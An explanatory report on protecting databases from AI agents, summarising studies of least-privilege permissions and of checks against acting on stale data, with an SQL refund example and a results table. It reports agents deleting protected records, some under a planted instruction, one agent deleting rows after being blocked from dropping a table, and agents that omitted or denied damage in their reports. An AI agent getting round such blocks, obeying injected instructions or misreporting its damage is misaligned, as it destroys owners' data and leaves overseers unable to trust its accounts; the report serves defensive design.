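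Least privilege reduced losses when it blocked the command that caused them. On Valkey, most losses of original records came from a command that empties an entire database, and blocking that command eliminated those losses. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, least privilege barely changed the loss of original records, because agents could still delete or change individual ones. Between a third and slightly more than half of those losses came from the planted instruction. When PostgreSQL blocked the agent from dropping or emptying a table in the disk-space task, the agent deleted rows from the same table instead in 6 of 36 runs.

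Least privilege had little effect on ordinary work, reducing success on simple tasks without a hazard by at most 9 percentage points. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, however, the models completed only 8 to 26 per cent of those tasks even with full permissions, so the test could not have detected a drop there.

Agents also often failed to say what they had broken. Of 739 runs with damage, at least 149, or 20 per cent, ended without a usable account of it. In 123 of these the agent wrote no report, almost always because it had run out of turns. In at least 26 of the 616 reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. The true number of faulty reports may be higher, because the researchers reread only those that their software had flagged. Staff should find out what changed by comparing the database with an earlier copy, using the gateway's log as a guide.

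The percentages may not hold for stronger models, because Kaya and colleagues tested no frontier models or commercial agents. A more capable model might avoid some mistakes, but it might also be better at carrying out a harmful command. On OpenSearch, the two models that could use the database well lost protected data in 27 per cent of hazardous runs, compared with 6 per cent for the two that could not. A larger model, tested with fewer repetitions, was more competent than the smaller models in its family but lost data about as often.

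The differences between databases are also uncertain. The models varied as much as the databases did, with losses from 3.0 to 16.8 per cent under default settings. Each figure is based on 432 runs, but these covered only 12 tasks, and repeated runs usually ended the same way. Some results reflect the test setup. For example, Valkey's production data was in the database where every connection starts, so an agent that forgot to switch databases could erase it while trying to clear the test data. The findings about Cassandra's snapshots and the unsafe backup copy are more reliable than the exact ranking because each has a clear mechanism.

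### Checking that the data have not changed

A write that was correct when the agent planned it can be wrong by the time it runs. The support agent might read that a parcel is missing and prepare a refund, but the courier delivers the parcel before the refund goes out. The amount, payee and rate are all normal, so the refund triggers no limit.

The obvious remedy is to read the order again before paying, but the order can still change between that check and the payment. The database has to check the data and make the change in one step. For the refund, the gateway could send this command:

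```
UPDATE orders
SET refund_status = 'sending'
WHERE id = 4817
  AND parcel_status = 'missing'
  AND refund_status = 'none';
```

If the update changes one row, the gateway sends the refund with its idempotency key. If it changes none, the gateway refuses the refund and prompts the agent to reread the order. The payment service is outside the database, so the parcel could still arrive just after the update. The shop can narrow that gap by making the courier's system check `refund_status` before recording a delivery, and by alerting staff if a refund is on its way.

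Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several conditions that such a check could use. They tested 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting access. For each one, they introduced some changes that made the planned write unsafe and others that did not. In one example, an agent plans to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. A new audit entry and a failed validation would both update the snapshot's record, but the agent should stop only after the failed validation, because the audit entry leaves the snapshot fit to publish.

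The three checks below ran on a PostgreSQL database while another program made its change at the worst possible moment. None allowed an unsafe write in 3,520 scripted attempts, but they differed in how much safe work they blocked. The third column covers the 1,600 attempts with a harmless change, and the last covers all 3,520.

| Check | When it refuses the write | Harmless changes blocked | Tasks completed safely |
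|---|---|---:|---:|
| System counter | Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Record version | This record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Required facts | A condition for the write no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

Writing without any check was unsafe in 45.5 per cent of attempts. Reading the record first and writing in a separate step was unsafe just as often, because another program changed the record between the two steps. The timing was deliberately chosen to cause conflicts, so these figures do not indicate how often they occur in practice.

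The check on required facts took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, so it adds little delay, but somebody has to write down every fact that matters. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their stated conditions did not cover, and the check missed all five. If the shop's rule mentions the parcel but not a fraud warning on the customer's account, the refund goes through despite the warning. A version check can detect changes to the order without such a list, but it would also miss the fraud warning if the warning is stored in a separate customer record.

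The shop could use the version check for large refunds, where missing a change is worse than an unnecessary delay, and the check on required facts for ordinary ones. An internal note added to an order would then delay a $300 refund but not a $30 one.

The gateway should save a record's version number when the agent reads it, rather than rely on the model to repeat the number. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number each model wrote in its request, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7 per cent of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave a different number from the one it had read. Sometimes that number happened to match the record's new version, so the database accepted a write based on old data. When the software recorded the versions instead, the same requests produced no unsafe writes.
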